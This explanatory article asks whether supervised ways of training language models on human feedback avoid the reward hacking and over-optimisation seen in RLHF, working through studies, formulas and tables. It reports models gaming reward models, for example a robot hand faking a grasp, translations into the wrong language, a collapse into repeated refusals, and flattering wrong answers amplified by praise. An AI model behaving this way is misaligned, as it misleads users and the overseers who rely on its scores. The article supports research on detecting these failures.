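# Does turning human feedback into supervised training avoid reward hacking in language models?

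## What problem was supervised training on feedback meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers get high ratings from the second network. In 2022, OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.

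By 2023 several research groups were proposing to use human feedback without reinforcement learning. They turned the human judgements into examples for ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce or classify the examples it is given. They objected to RLHF because a model can learn to score well without getting better, and because the algorithm is awkward to run.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to 2011 work on learning from pairwise preferences. It explains that human feedback was meant to avoid the problems of hand-written reward functions, which are hard to get right and have loopholes that reinforcement learning tends to find. The reward functions that networks learn from human feedback turned out to have loopholes too.

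### The pipeline on one example

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man writes that he is nervous about his first ever date tomorrow, a half-hour cycle ride to the beach, and asks for tips. The model has to summarise this in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

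Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The man had added his own short summary to the post, and the model learns to predict that summary token by token, along with the summaries from a filtered set of 123,169 posts. This teaches the model to write summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad human summaries as well as good ones. The resulting model is the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training).

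Labellers then compare pairs of machine-written summaries of the same post. For the beach post, summary A mentions a date with a girl the poster met a few days ago and his questions about what to bring and what to do. Summary B mentions his first ever date, the cycling, his nerves and his request for tips. If a labeller picks B, the result is a preference pair, with B as the chosen answer and A as the rejected one. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons of this kind.

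To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and lets the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(x, B) − r(x, A)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that B wins about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. The reward model is a network, usually a copy of the language model with a single number as its output, that learns these scores by minimising the average over all pairs of

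loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss for the pair is 0.31 if the network scores B one point above A, and 1.31 if it scores A one point above B. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that comparisons therefore can't reveal an absolute level of quality. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of the human-written summaries.

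The labels are also noisy, with two trained people choosing differently on roughly one comparison in four. The researchers on the summarisation project agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT project, reports 72.6% agreement between labellers, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt.

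In the last stage the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring summaries more probable, in steps that it keeps deliberately small. The score that PPO maximises includes a deduction for drift:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π is the policy, π_ref the frozen reference policy, and β the weight on staying close to it. If the policy now gives summary B 148 times the probability it had at the start, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 5, so with β = 0.1 the summary's reward falls by half a point. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another, in units called nats. The objective is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy.

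Stiennon and colleagues use the deduction to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times its size. But the pipeline required a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days.

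### Goodhart's law, measured

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reward model is a measure of what people like, and RLHF makes it a target. Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimising hard against this target. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, using progressively weaker KL penalties to allow more optimisation, and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while their predicted quality stayed high. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human preference.

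Measuring a precise curve with human labels would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a model. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against a proxy and measured the gold score throughout.

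They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model's weights alone: it draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n the KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers amounts to a move of about 6 nats. Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two simple curves fit:

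best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gold reward, measured relative to the starting policy. The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a controls the rise in reward and b controls the fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at the origin, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small d. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the curve extrapolated well.

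One question illustrates the scores, though individual questions are much less orderly than the averages. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of a hundred, it was a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, gave higher gold scores and a gentler decline, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. But a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. The KL penalty, which OpenAI had put into InstructGPT to mitigate over-optimisation, acted like early stopping, halting the policy sooner on the same curve without improving the curve. Gao and colleagues warn that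 the result for the penalty may depend heavily on training settings.

The best-of-n curve is probably the paper's most important result on whether supervised methods avoid reward hacking. Best-of-n uses no reinforcement learning and does not train the policy, yet its gold reward still rises and then falls, at a smaller KL divergence than PPO's. The two methods look fairly similar when gold score is plotted against proxy score, though PPO reaches a somewhat higher peak. Selecting hard on an imperfect score is therefore enough to cause the decline, even without PPO.

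The experiment can measure only the gap between the proxy and the gold model's labels, because those labels are correct by definition. With human labellers there is a second gap, between what they choose and what they actually want. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and only appeared to grasp a ball, because the people watching had rewarded the appearance. The experiment also covered only one kind of task in detail, and a gold model and a proxy from the same family may resemble each other more than a proxy resembles a person.

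### Why the score and the quality come apart

The literature offers two main explanations. The first is that training comes to rely on the reward model's scores for answers unlike any it has seen. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Deciphered* that human ratings cover a minute fraction of all possible prompts and answers, and that a great many scoring functions fit those ratings perfectly but give different scores to everything else. As the policy changes, it produces answers outside the rated set, where the score is a guess. They name this failure to generalise as one of the primary causes of reward hacking. A larger β helps by keeping the policy near answers that the reward model scores more accurately, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

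The second explanation is that the reward model has learned the wrong features, even for text like its training data. The standard example is length. In the beach post, summary B is three words longer than summary A, but it also mentions that this is a first date, which is presumably what the reader needs to know. The network cannot learn from one preference for B which difference mattered, and thousands of pairs won't be enough if better summaries also tend to be longer. Stiennon and colleagues found a bias towards longer summaries when they had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

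Gao and colleagues try to work out how much each cause contributes. In the simplest case the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both with normal distributions. Then the expected gain in gold reward is a fixed share of the gain in proxy reward:

share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent improvement is real. The real gain is smaller than the apparent one but never negative, so this kind of noise can explain why gold reward lags behind the proxy but not why it falls. The researchers expect a mistaken feature such as length to behave much like noise in their experiments. They attribute the fall mostly to unfamiliar answers: longer answers may well be better within the range of the training data but stop being better outside it. This is their interpretation of the curves, and they did not test it separately.

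### The claim, and its three parts

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) criticises RLHF because reinforcement learning "often suffers from imperfect reward functions and relies on extremely challenging optimizations". It instead trains a model on answers together with the feedback those answers received. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), which fine-tunes a model on its own best-scored answers, criticises RLHF as unstable and susceptible to reward hacking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses a classification loss on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this improves training stability, but the original paper left open how over-optimisation would appear in its method.

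These statements run together three claims that could easily have different answers.

One hope is that supervised methods over-optimise less. Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward, or whatever objective the training uses, still improves while true quality falls. Detecting it requires a better measure of quality, such as a gold model or a panel of people. The reasoning behind the hope is that a method that learns from a fixed set of answers does not search for new ones that fool a reward model.

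Another claim is that supervised methods exploit faulty feedback less. Reward hacking is behaviour that gains reward through a fault in the feedback or the grader instead of by doing the task well. It is still a problem. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives models tasks with tools, the share of exploits ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares the 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reinforcement learning, but treats the comparison as only suggestive. With human feedback, the fault may be in the labels. If labellers reward a robot hand that only seems to hold the ball, a method could fit their judgements perfectly and still teach the wrong thing.

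The remaining claim is that supervised methods train more stably. Training is unstable when the loss diverges, the policy collapses onto a few answers, or the outcome varies greatly with the random seed and small changes of settings. Liu, Shi and Sun warn of unstable training when a policy maximises a learned reward without a KL penalty. But some of the instability in RLHF arises outside the reinforcement learning. OpenAI used 6-billion-parameter reward models for InstructGPT partly because training 175-billion-parameter ones, itself a supervised task, could be unstable. Stability is also weak evidence for the other two claims, since the curves of Gao and colleagues still go down even though they are smooth enough to describe with two constants.

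## Does imitating the best-scored answers avoid reward hacking?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest alternative to reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt and is then fine-tuned on the one that the reward model scores highest. This is easier to run than PPO, but it still trains the model to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, and in several experiments it led to reward hacking.

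### How the method works

For the Reddit post about the first date, a round of training goes like this:

1. The current policy writes, say, eight summaries of the post.
2. The reward model scores all eight.
3. The highest-scoring summary goes into a training set and the other seven go in the bin.
4. Once a thousand or more posts have gone through these steps, the policy trains on the kept summaries with the ordinary token-by-token loss of supervised fine-tuning.

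The updated policy then writes eight new summaries, and the next round begins.

*RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning; Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used 2,048 prompts per round and between 8 and 32 answers per prompt, and repeated the cycle until the reward stopped rising, which took between 10 and 18 rounds. Expert iteration is an older name for much the same idea. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the model answers new instructions by best-of-n sampling and then trains on the highest-scoring answers. Meta also fine-tuned Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs, according to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025).

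*Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) reuses each batch of samples for several rounds of training, because sampling takes a lot of compute. In a "Grow" step, the policy writes a large batch of answers. In several "Improve" steps, it trains on the answers that score above a threshold, which rises each time, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training data also includes the original human-written examples, to stop the policy from drifting too far. *Beyond Human Data* applies a similar loop to problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, so the filter only has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

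The mildest variant uses no reward model or fresh samples. Developers fine-tune on the chosen answer from each preference pair and ignore the rejected one. If both answers came from the starting policy, this is imitating the best of two, with the labeller as judge. By the best-of-n formula, this moves the policy only 0.19 nats, so there is little pressure to exploit faults in the labels and little room for improvement. When Mukobi and colleagues tried this, they also noticed that most of the chosen answers in their data were better than the rejected ones but still quite bad.

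### Filtering is a kind of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on language models usually relies on a policy gradient. The model writes an answer, and training makes that answer more probable in proportion to its reward. The direction in which to change the weights is

∇ E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π

Now take supervised training on filtered samples. Let F(x, y) be 1 if the filter keeps an answer and 0 if it doesn't. Up to a constant, training on the kept answers moves the weights in the direction

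E[F(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π_old

where π_old is the copy of the model that wrote the samples. On the first training step the model and the copy are identical, so the two expressions match, with F in place of the reward. Fine-tuning on filtered fresh samples therefore begins as a policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1. Gulcehre and colleagues point out this similarity for ReST. The match weakens as the model goes on training on the same batch and moves away from the copy.

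PPO has components that this method lacks, such as a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. PPO can also directly lower the probability of a bad answer, whereas this method makes rejected answers less likely only by making the kept ones more likely. These differences may well affect stability, but both methods use the same reward model to determine which answers count as good.

Keeping only the best of n answers also rewards high scores more steeply than it appears to. An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of everything the policy might write beats the other n − 1 samples with probability u^(n−1). With n = 16, a median answer is kept about once in 33,000 attempts, while an answer at the 99th percentile is kept 86% of the time.

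Dong and colleagues suggest that RAFT is more robust than PPO to noise in the reward because it uses ranks. Doubling every score, for example, would disturb PPO without changing the ranking. But ranking can't help when the reward model puts the wrong answer first.

### What happens over repeated rounds

A single round of best-of-4 applies little optimisation pressure, but the pressure builds up when the method is repeated. In an idealised case, we can calculate exactly how fast it grows.

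Suppose the reward model stays fixed, no two answers tie, and each round imitates its best-of-n answers perfectly. As before, an answer's u is the fraction of the *starting* policy's answers that it beats on proxy score. An answer from the starting policy falls below a given value u with probability u. The best of n falls below that value only if all n answers do, which has probability uⁿ. After one round, the policy's own answers follow this distribution. In the second round, all n answers come from the new policy, so the probability becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²). After t rounds, it is u^(n^t).

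This is the distribution of the best of N answers from the starting policy, with N = n^t. In other words, t rounds of imitating the best of n produce the same policy as a single best-of-N search. The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n therefore applies, with N in place of n. It follows from the density of u, which is N·u^(N−1):

KL = log N + (N − 1)·E[log u] = log N − (N − 1)/N

because the average of log u under that density is −1/N.

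The table below shows this for n = 4. The last column gives the share of answers with a fault that the reward model always scores above everything else. This share starts at one in a thousand and is 1 − 0.999^N after t rounds.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single search | KL from the start (nats) | Answers with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% |
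| 2 | best of 16 | 1.84 | 1.6% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 3.17 | 6.2% |
| 4 | best of 256 | 4.55 | 23% |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 5.93 | 64% |
| 6 | best of 4,096 | 7.32 | 98% |

Four rounds can match best-of-256 with only 16 samples per prompt in total, so repetition allows strong optimisation with few samples. In this idealised case, the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues measured also applies directly, including the part where true quality falls. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* cites a theoretical result that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed, and repeated imitation quickly makes the effective n large.

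Real training falls well short of perfect imitation. In one RAFT experiment, the policy started with an average reward of 0.77, and the best of 32 of its answers averaged 3.43, which a perfect imitator would have reached after one round. The trained model finished at 2.29, a little over halfway between the two, even though such runs typically took ten to twelve rounds. The table is therefore best read as an upper limit on how fast the pressure grows.

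The calculation also assumes that nobody updates the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations, scored by a gold reward model, in which the reward model improved with each iteration. Over-optimisation shrank as the reward model improved, but the gains levelled off after about three iterations and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each iteration from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it made optimisation less flexible. The study concerns RLHF rather than imitation, but the calculation above would also support restarting, which stops the exponent from growing.

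### A translation model that answered in the wrong language

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest case of over-optimisation under plain RAFT. The reward came from a quality-estimation model, a network trained on human ratings to score translations without a reference translation. The researchers trained Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and NLLB-200 (1.3 billion), each on one group of languages with plenty of training data and another with little. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, they generated eight candidate translations per sentence and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. They checked true quality with BLEURT, a separate metric that correlates strongly with human preferences.

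In three of the four settings, BLEURT fell while the reward rose. In two of these, BLEURT improved at first, and in the third it declined from the start. The worst result was for NLLB-200 on the Ukrainian, Czech and English group, where the average BLEURT score on the test set dropped from 59.4 to 41.4. For Ukrainian to English, it dropped from 62.7 to 33.2.

The researchers found two common faults in the outputs: translations of the wrong length and translations into the wrong language. For example, one Chinese phrase means roughly "the rule of drinking Red Label Whisky". The reward model gave the correct English translation a score of 2.84, a German translation 4.58, and an English translation that added an invented list of rules about drinking responsibly 5.60. These errors were rare for much of the training and then surged, which is the pattern in the last column of the table.

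Scores on COMET, another translation metric, did not reflect the collapse. In the worst setting, the average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6. He et al. suggest that COMET was vulnerable to the same errors as the reward model because the two are similar. An evaluator from the same family as the reward model can therefore be a poor way to detect reward hacking.

The researchers repaired most of the damage with a simple rule that discarded any candidate with an implausible length or in the wrong language. The worst setting then finished at 65.9, above where it had started. In a separate test of translation between Chinese and English, professional translators judged the repaired Llama 2 model at least as good as the one without feedback training in 92.5% of cases in one direction and 87.3% in the other. But the rule catches only faults that somebody has noticed and can detect automatically,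 and the researchers say hallucinations remain a problem.

Early stopping also helped. With the checkpoint that had the best development score, plain RAFT still beat the starting model in most settings. The experiment didn't include PPO, so it can't show whether PPO would have hacked the reward more or less.

### Early comparisons with PPO

Gulcehre and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both compared their methods with PPO, and both suggest that their own is less exposed to hacking.

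On a German-to-English benchmark, ReST raised the average reward from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after two. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as the one-step version. Gulcehre and colleagues argue that learning from a fixed dataset is less prone to hacking, and they found that PPO quickly exploited weaknesses in two other translation metrics when these were used as rewards. But ReST's Grow step draws new answers from the improved policy, so it loses some of the protection of a fixed dataset.

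The figures for ReST are also averages of the same score that the filter used. In one test, ReST combined with best-of-200 sampling reached the highest possible score, above the human reference translations. The translations could be superb or the score could be faulty, and the score alone can't show which. Human raters did prefer ReST's translations to those of a purely supervised model, so at least some of the improvement was real.

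Dong and colleagues used RAFT and PPO to train LLaMA-7B, Meta's earlier open model, on conversations about being helpful and harmless. RAFT reached a reward of 2.29 and PPO 2.08. RAFT also had slightly better perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts human-chosen answers. Seven people compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred RAFT's to those of one PPO model by 66 to 14, with 20 ties. They preferred RAFT's answers to those of a PPO model with a weaker KL penalty by only 44 to 32. The comparison wasn't quite even, because memory limits meant the researchers had to train PPO with LoRA, which updates only small add-on matrices, while RAFT updated the whole model.

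They argue that developers can check for hacking by reading the filtered answers before training on them. This is an advantage, and He and colleagues found the wrong-language translations through manual inspection. But it only works if someone reads the answers and recognises the fault.

### SuperHF: does the supervised loss prevent hacking?

Mukobi and colleagues tried to measure hacking itself. Their method, SuperHF, takes one prompt at a time, samples 16 answers from a version of LLaMA-7B, picks the best-scored answer y*, and takes one training step on

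loss = −log π(y*|x) + β·KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the best answer. The second keeps the policy near the reference policy, but with the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual RLHF penalty. RLHF's version mainly penalizes a policy for giving answers that the reference policy would rarely give, while SuperHF's mainly penalizes it for no longer giving answers that the reference policy would give, so SuperHF's is well suited to preserving variety.

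Good settings were much easier to find for SuperHF than for RLHF. In hyperparameter sweeps of 100 runs, the loss exploded in 37% of the RLHF runs and in none of the SuperHF runs. The reward rose over training in 15.0% of the RLHF runs and in 85.4% of the SuperHF runs. But when the researchers fixed the best settings for each method and repeated the training with 20 random seeds, the two were about equally stable. SuperHF also took about six times as long to train.

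To test for reward hacking, the SuperHF paper compared training with and without the KL term. With the KL weight β set to 0, leaving only the supervised loss, the policy earned its highest rewards, but its answers became nearly identical. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated "our community standards", and then kept repeating itself. It gave this reply or a close variant to nearly every hostile prompt in the test and to some harmless ones. With β = 0.35, the reward was slightly lower, but the answers stayed almost as varied as those of the original model.

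Since the two runs differed only in the KL term, this is good evidence that the KL term, not the supervised loss, prevented the collapse. Starting from a model already tuned to follow instructions also widened the range of β that gave both high reward and varied answers.

#### How good was the measure of hacking?

The researchers measured variety with METEOR, a score from machine translation that compares the wording of two passages. They compared pairs of answers to different prompts and treated high average similarity as a sign of hacking. This works well for detecting a model that gives everyone the same reply, but it would miss a hack that produces different wording each time, such as translating every sentence into the wrong language or padding every answer with invented detail. It could also count sensible behaviour as hacking, since polite refusals of dangerous requests tend to sound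 alike. SuperHF's KL term protects variety almost by design, so the measure favours SuperHF.

A more direct measure showed almost no difference between SuperHF and RLHF. In an appendix, Mukobi and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4 rated how much answers used needless pleasantries to score well with a reward model, on a ten-point scale where higher is better. SuperHF averaged 7.27 and RLHF averaged 7.03, while the Alpaca model from which both were trained averaged 7.23. The standard deviations were about 2.

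GPT-4 also compared answers from eight models in pairs. The SuperHF model trained from the instruction-tuned version ranked first. The one trained directly from LLaMA did worse, as did both RLHF models, and the researchers suspect that all three had over-optimised. In direct comparisons, the top SuperHF model beat its RLHF counterpart only 45% of the time. This result is very noisy, because there were only 640 comparisons across 28 pairings, but it doesn't show a clear advantage for SuperHF.

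They had scored held-out answers with a second reward model, trained on different prompts from the same datasets. The two reward models agreed closely, but each predicted human choices only 67% of the time. This check would have missed a fault that both models had learned from the shared data, much as COMET missed the wrong-language translations.

#### How strong was the PPO baseline?

Mukobi and colleagues spent months and hundreds of runs tuning PPO, but their version still seems to have underperformed. It barely improved the reward when it started from plain LLaMA. When they varied the KL penalty, the average reward was −1.85 with β = 0.2 and −2.86 with no penalty. Removing the penalty should make it easier to raise the proxy score, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, PPO without a penalty raised it steadily. Mukobi and colleagues attributed their own result to unstable training.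 A PPO run that fails to raise the proxy score provides little evidence about how PPO leads to reward hacking.

Dubois and colleagues got much larger gains from PPO in the same year with an instruction-tuned LLaMA of the same size. They trained models on about 10,000 human comparisons and measured how often people preferred each model's answers to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. PPO raised this win rate from 44% to 55%, more than any other training method they tested, including expert iteration and fine-tuning on chosen answers. The data and judges differed from those in the SuperHF study, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that much of SuperHF's lead over PPO came from how hard PPO was to tune.

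## Does conditioning on feedback avoid reward hacking?

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards most of the model's answers, whereas feedback conditioning can use all of them. The model trains on good and bad answers, each labelled with the feedback it received, and the developer later prompts it with the label for good feedback. A model that learns to write answers people praise will also learn to flatter them if flattery earns praise, although supporters hope that conditioning avoids reward hacking because the training loss contains no score to maximise. A single round of conditioning usually changes the model only mildly, but repeated rounds can change it as much as reinforcement learning does.

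### From target scores to sentences

The idea came from work on games and simulated robots. In *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a transformer learned from recordings of past play. Each step of a recording lists the total reward still to come, the situation and the action taken, and the model learns to predict the action from the rest. To use the model, the developer enters a high target for total reward, and the model predicts the action that would normally go with it. The program then lowers the target by the reward the action earned and repeats.

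In a small demonstration, Chen and colleagues trained the model on random walks on a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. None of the data came from an expert, but the model produced shortest paths when conditioned on the highest possible return. They also tried imitating only the top-scoring fraction of the data. In most environments, Decision Transformer performed roughly as well as imitation with the best choice of fraction, which suggests that conditioning and filtering have similar effects.

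*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) brought the idea to language models. The method scores the model's samples, sorts them into five equal groups by reward, and puts a special token for its group in front of each sample. The model trains on all five groups with the ordinary language-modelling loss and a KL penalty. It then generates new samples conditioned on the top group's token, and the cycle repeats.

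"Quark: Controllable Text Generation with Reinforced Unlearning" used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic, with Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, as the reward. Given 25 attempts at continuing a prompt, the original model produced at least one toxic continuation 52.0% of the time. Quark reduced this to 3.5% and PPO to 4.4%. The Perspective API also scored the test outputs, so these figures would not reveal text that fooled the classifier. On prompts like those used in training, human judges rated Quark's text less toxic than PPO's in 12% of comparisons and PPO's less toxic in another 12%. On story-writing prompts, they favored Quark by 15% to 8%.

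#### Chain of Hindsight

In Chain of Hindsight, Liu and colleagues replace the tokens with words and show the model two answers in a row. For the post about the first date, a training sequence could contain the post, the words "a worse summary" followed by summary A, and then "a good summary" followed by summary B. The model can compare the two summaries as it learns to write the second. After training, the prompt ends with the words that introduce a good answer.

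The loss counts only the answer tokens, so the model reads the feedback words but doesn't learn to produce them. Liu and colleagues say that learning to produce them would interfere with its writing. The two answers are often similar, so the model could do well by copying most of the first answer into the second. To discourage this, Liu and colleagues hide a random 0–5% of the earlier tokens during training. They also mix in some of the original pretraining text to preserve general language ability.

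In the human evaluation, 75 hired raters compared summaries from differently trained versions of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On average across accuracy, coherence and coverage, they preferred Chain of Hindsight to RLHF by 45.3% to 30.8%, with 24.0% ties. The lead was smallest on accuracy, at 38.7% to 31.8%. Chain of Hindsight also beat a simpler version that attaches a feedback label to a single answer, by 42.3% to 29.6%.

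The study measured quality but did not track over-optimisation, so its preference figures could mean that Chain of Hindsight was better at summarising, or that the RLHF model was badly tuned or over-optimised.

#### Training on revised answers

Researchers can also use written criticism to produce new training answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes early work by Scheurer and colleagues (2023), who trained a model on answers revised in response to criticism, without showing it the criticism itself. Because the model imitates revised answers rather than selected ones, a mistaken criticism can put a mistake into the training data. Later methods kept the criticism in the model's input. Tayal and colleagues warn that such models may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

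### The feedback-conditional policy

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for this family of methods. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, they say that their feedback-conditional policy matches reinforcement learning while avoiding the risk of reward hacking.

The first stage works offline. A reference policy writes answers, a person or another model comments on each one, and the new policy learns to predict the answer from the prompt and the comment together. With enough data and a perfect fit, the policy's answers to a request for praise follow from Bayes' rule:

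P(y|x, praise) = π_ref(y|x) · p(praise|x, y) / Z(x)

Here p(praise|x, y) is the probability that answer y gets the praise, and Z(x) is the overall probability that an answer from the reference policy gets it. The policy therefore gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the reference policy's praised answers.

Luo and colleagues prove that this distribution is also the solution to a KL-constrained reward problem. Take any policy π, and write out its KL divergence from P, averaging over π's own answers:

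KL(π ‖ P) = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − log p(praise|x, y)] + log Z(x)

The first two terms inside the average make up the KL divergence from the reference policy. Rearranging gives

E[log p(praise|x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ P)

The left side is the RLHF objective from the first section, with log p(praise|x, y) as the reward and β = 1. On the right, log Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The left side is therefore largest when π = P. (Direct preference optimisation builds on a general form of this result.)

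The method therefore has an implicit reward, even though nobody computes it. Perfect conditioning on praise and perfect RLHF with this reward would produce the same policy, including any tendency to flatter. This is harmless if correct answers always get praise and wrong ones never do, because the formula then gives wrong answers a probability of zero.

### A flattering wrong answer

Suppose the reference policy gives a flattering wrong answer 10% of the time and an honest, correct one 90% of the time. Suppose also that raters praise the flattering answer 90% of the time and the honest one 50% of the time. The chance of praise is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, and flattering answers make up 0.09/0.54, or 16.7%, of the praised answers. Conditioning on praise has made the wrong answer more common, even without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

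One round of conditioning does limited damage because it can't multiply an answer's probability by more than 1/Z, which is about 1.85 here. When raters praise a large share of ordinary answers, asking for praise selects only weakly, leaving little room for hacking or improvement. The limit is much looser when the requested praise is rare. If only one answer in a thousand earns it, conditioning can make some answers up to a thousand times more likely.

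Luo and colleagues follow the offline stage with "online bootstrapping", in which the policy writes answers to prompts that request praise, the grader comments on the new answers, and the policy trains on both. In the ideal case, with a single wording of praise, each round multiplies the probabilities by p(praise|x, y) again. In the example, the odds of a flattering answer against an honest one start at 1 to 9 and grow by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 per round. Counting the offline stage as the first round, flattering answers make up 26.5% of answers after two rounds, 39.3% after three, and a majority after four.

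Meanwhile, the share of answers that win praise rises from 54% to 66% over the first three rounds. Someone who saw only the feedback would think training was going well. This is over-optimisation, even though the model is trained only to predict its own answers from the comments they received.

After t rounds of bootstrapping, the formula gives a policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) · p(praise|x, y)^t, which is the solution to the same reward problem with a KL penalty weight of β = 1/t. Three rounds therefore have the same effect as cutting β from 1 to 1/3. Real models fit each round imperfectly, and Luo and colleagues used many different wordings of praise, so the pressure toward praised outputs should grow more slowly in practice.

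### Does the experiment show that it avoids hacking?

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, mainly on mathematics problems. GPT-5-nano wrote a comment on each answer and gave it a numerical score. They trained the feedback-conditional policy on the comments and compared it mainly with a policy trained on the scores using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score exceeds the group's average.

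The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% |
| Feedback-conditional policy, offline only | 28.8% |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Feedback-conditional policy after bootstrapping | 38.7% |

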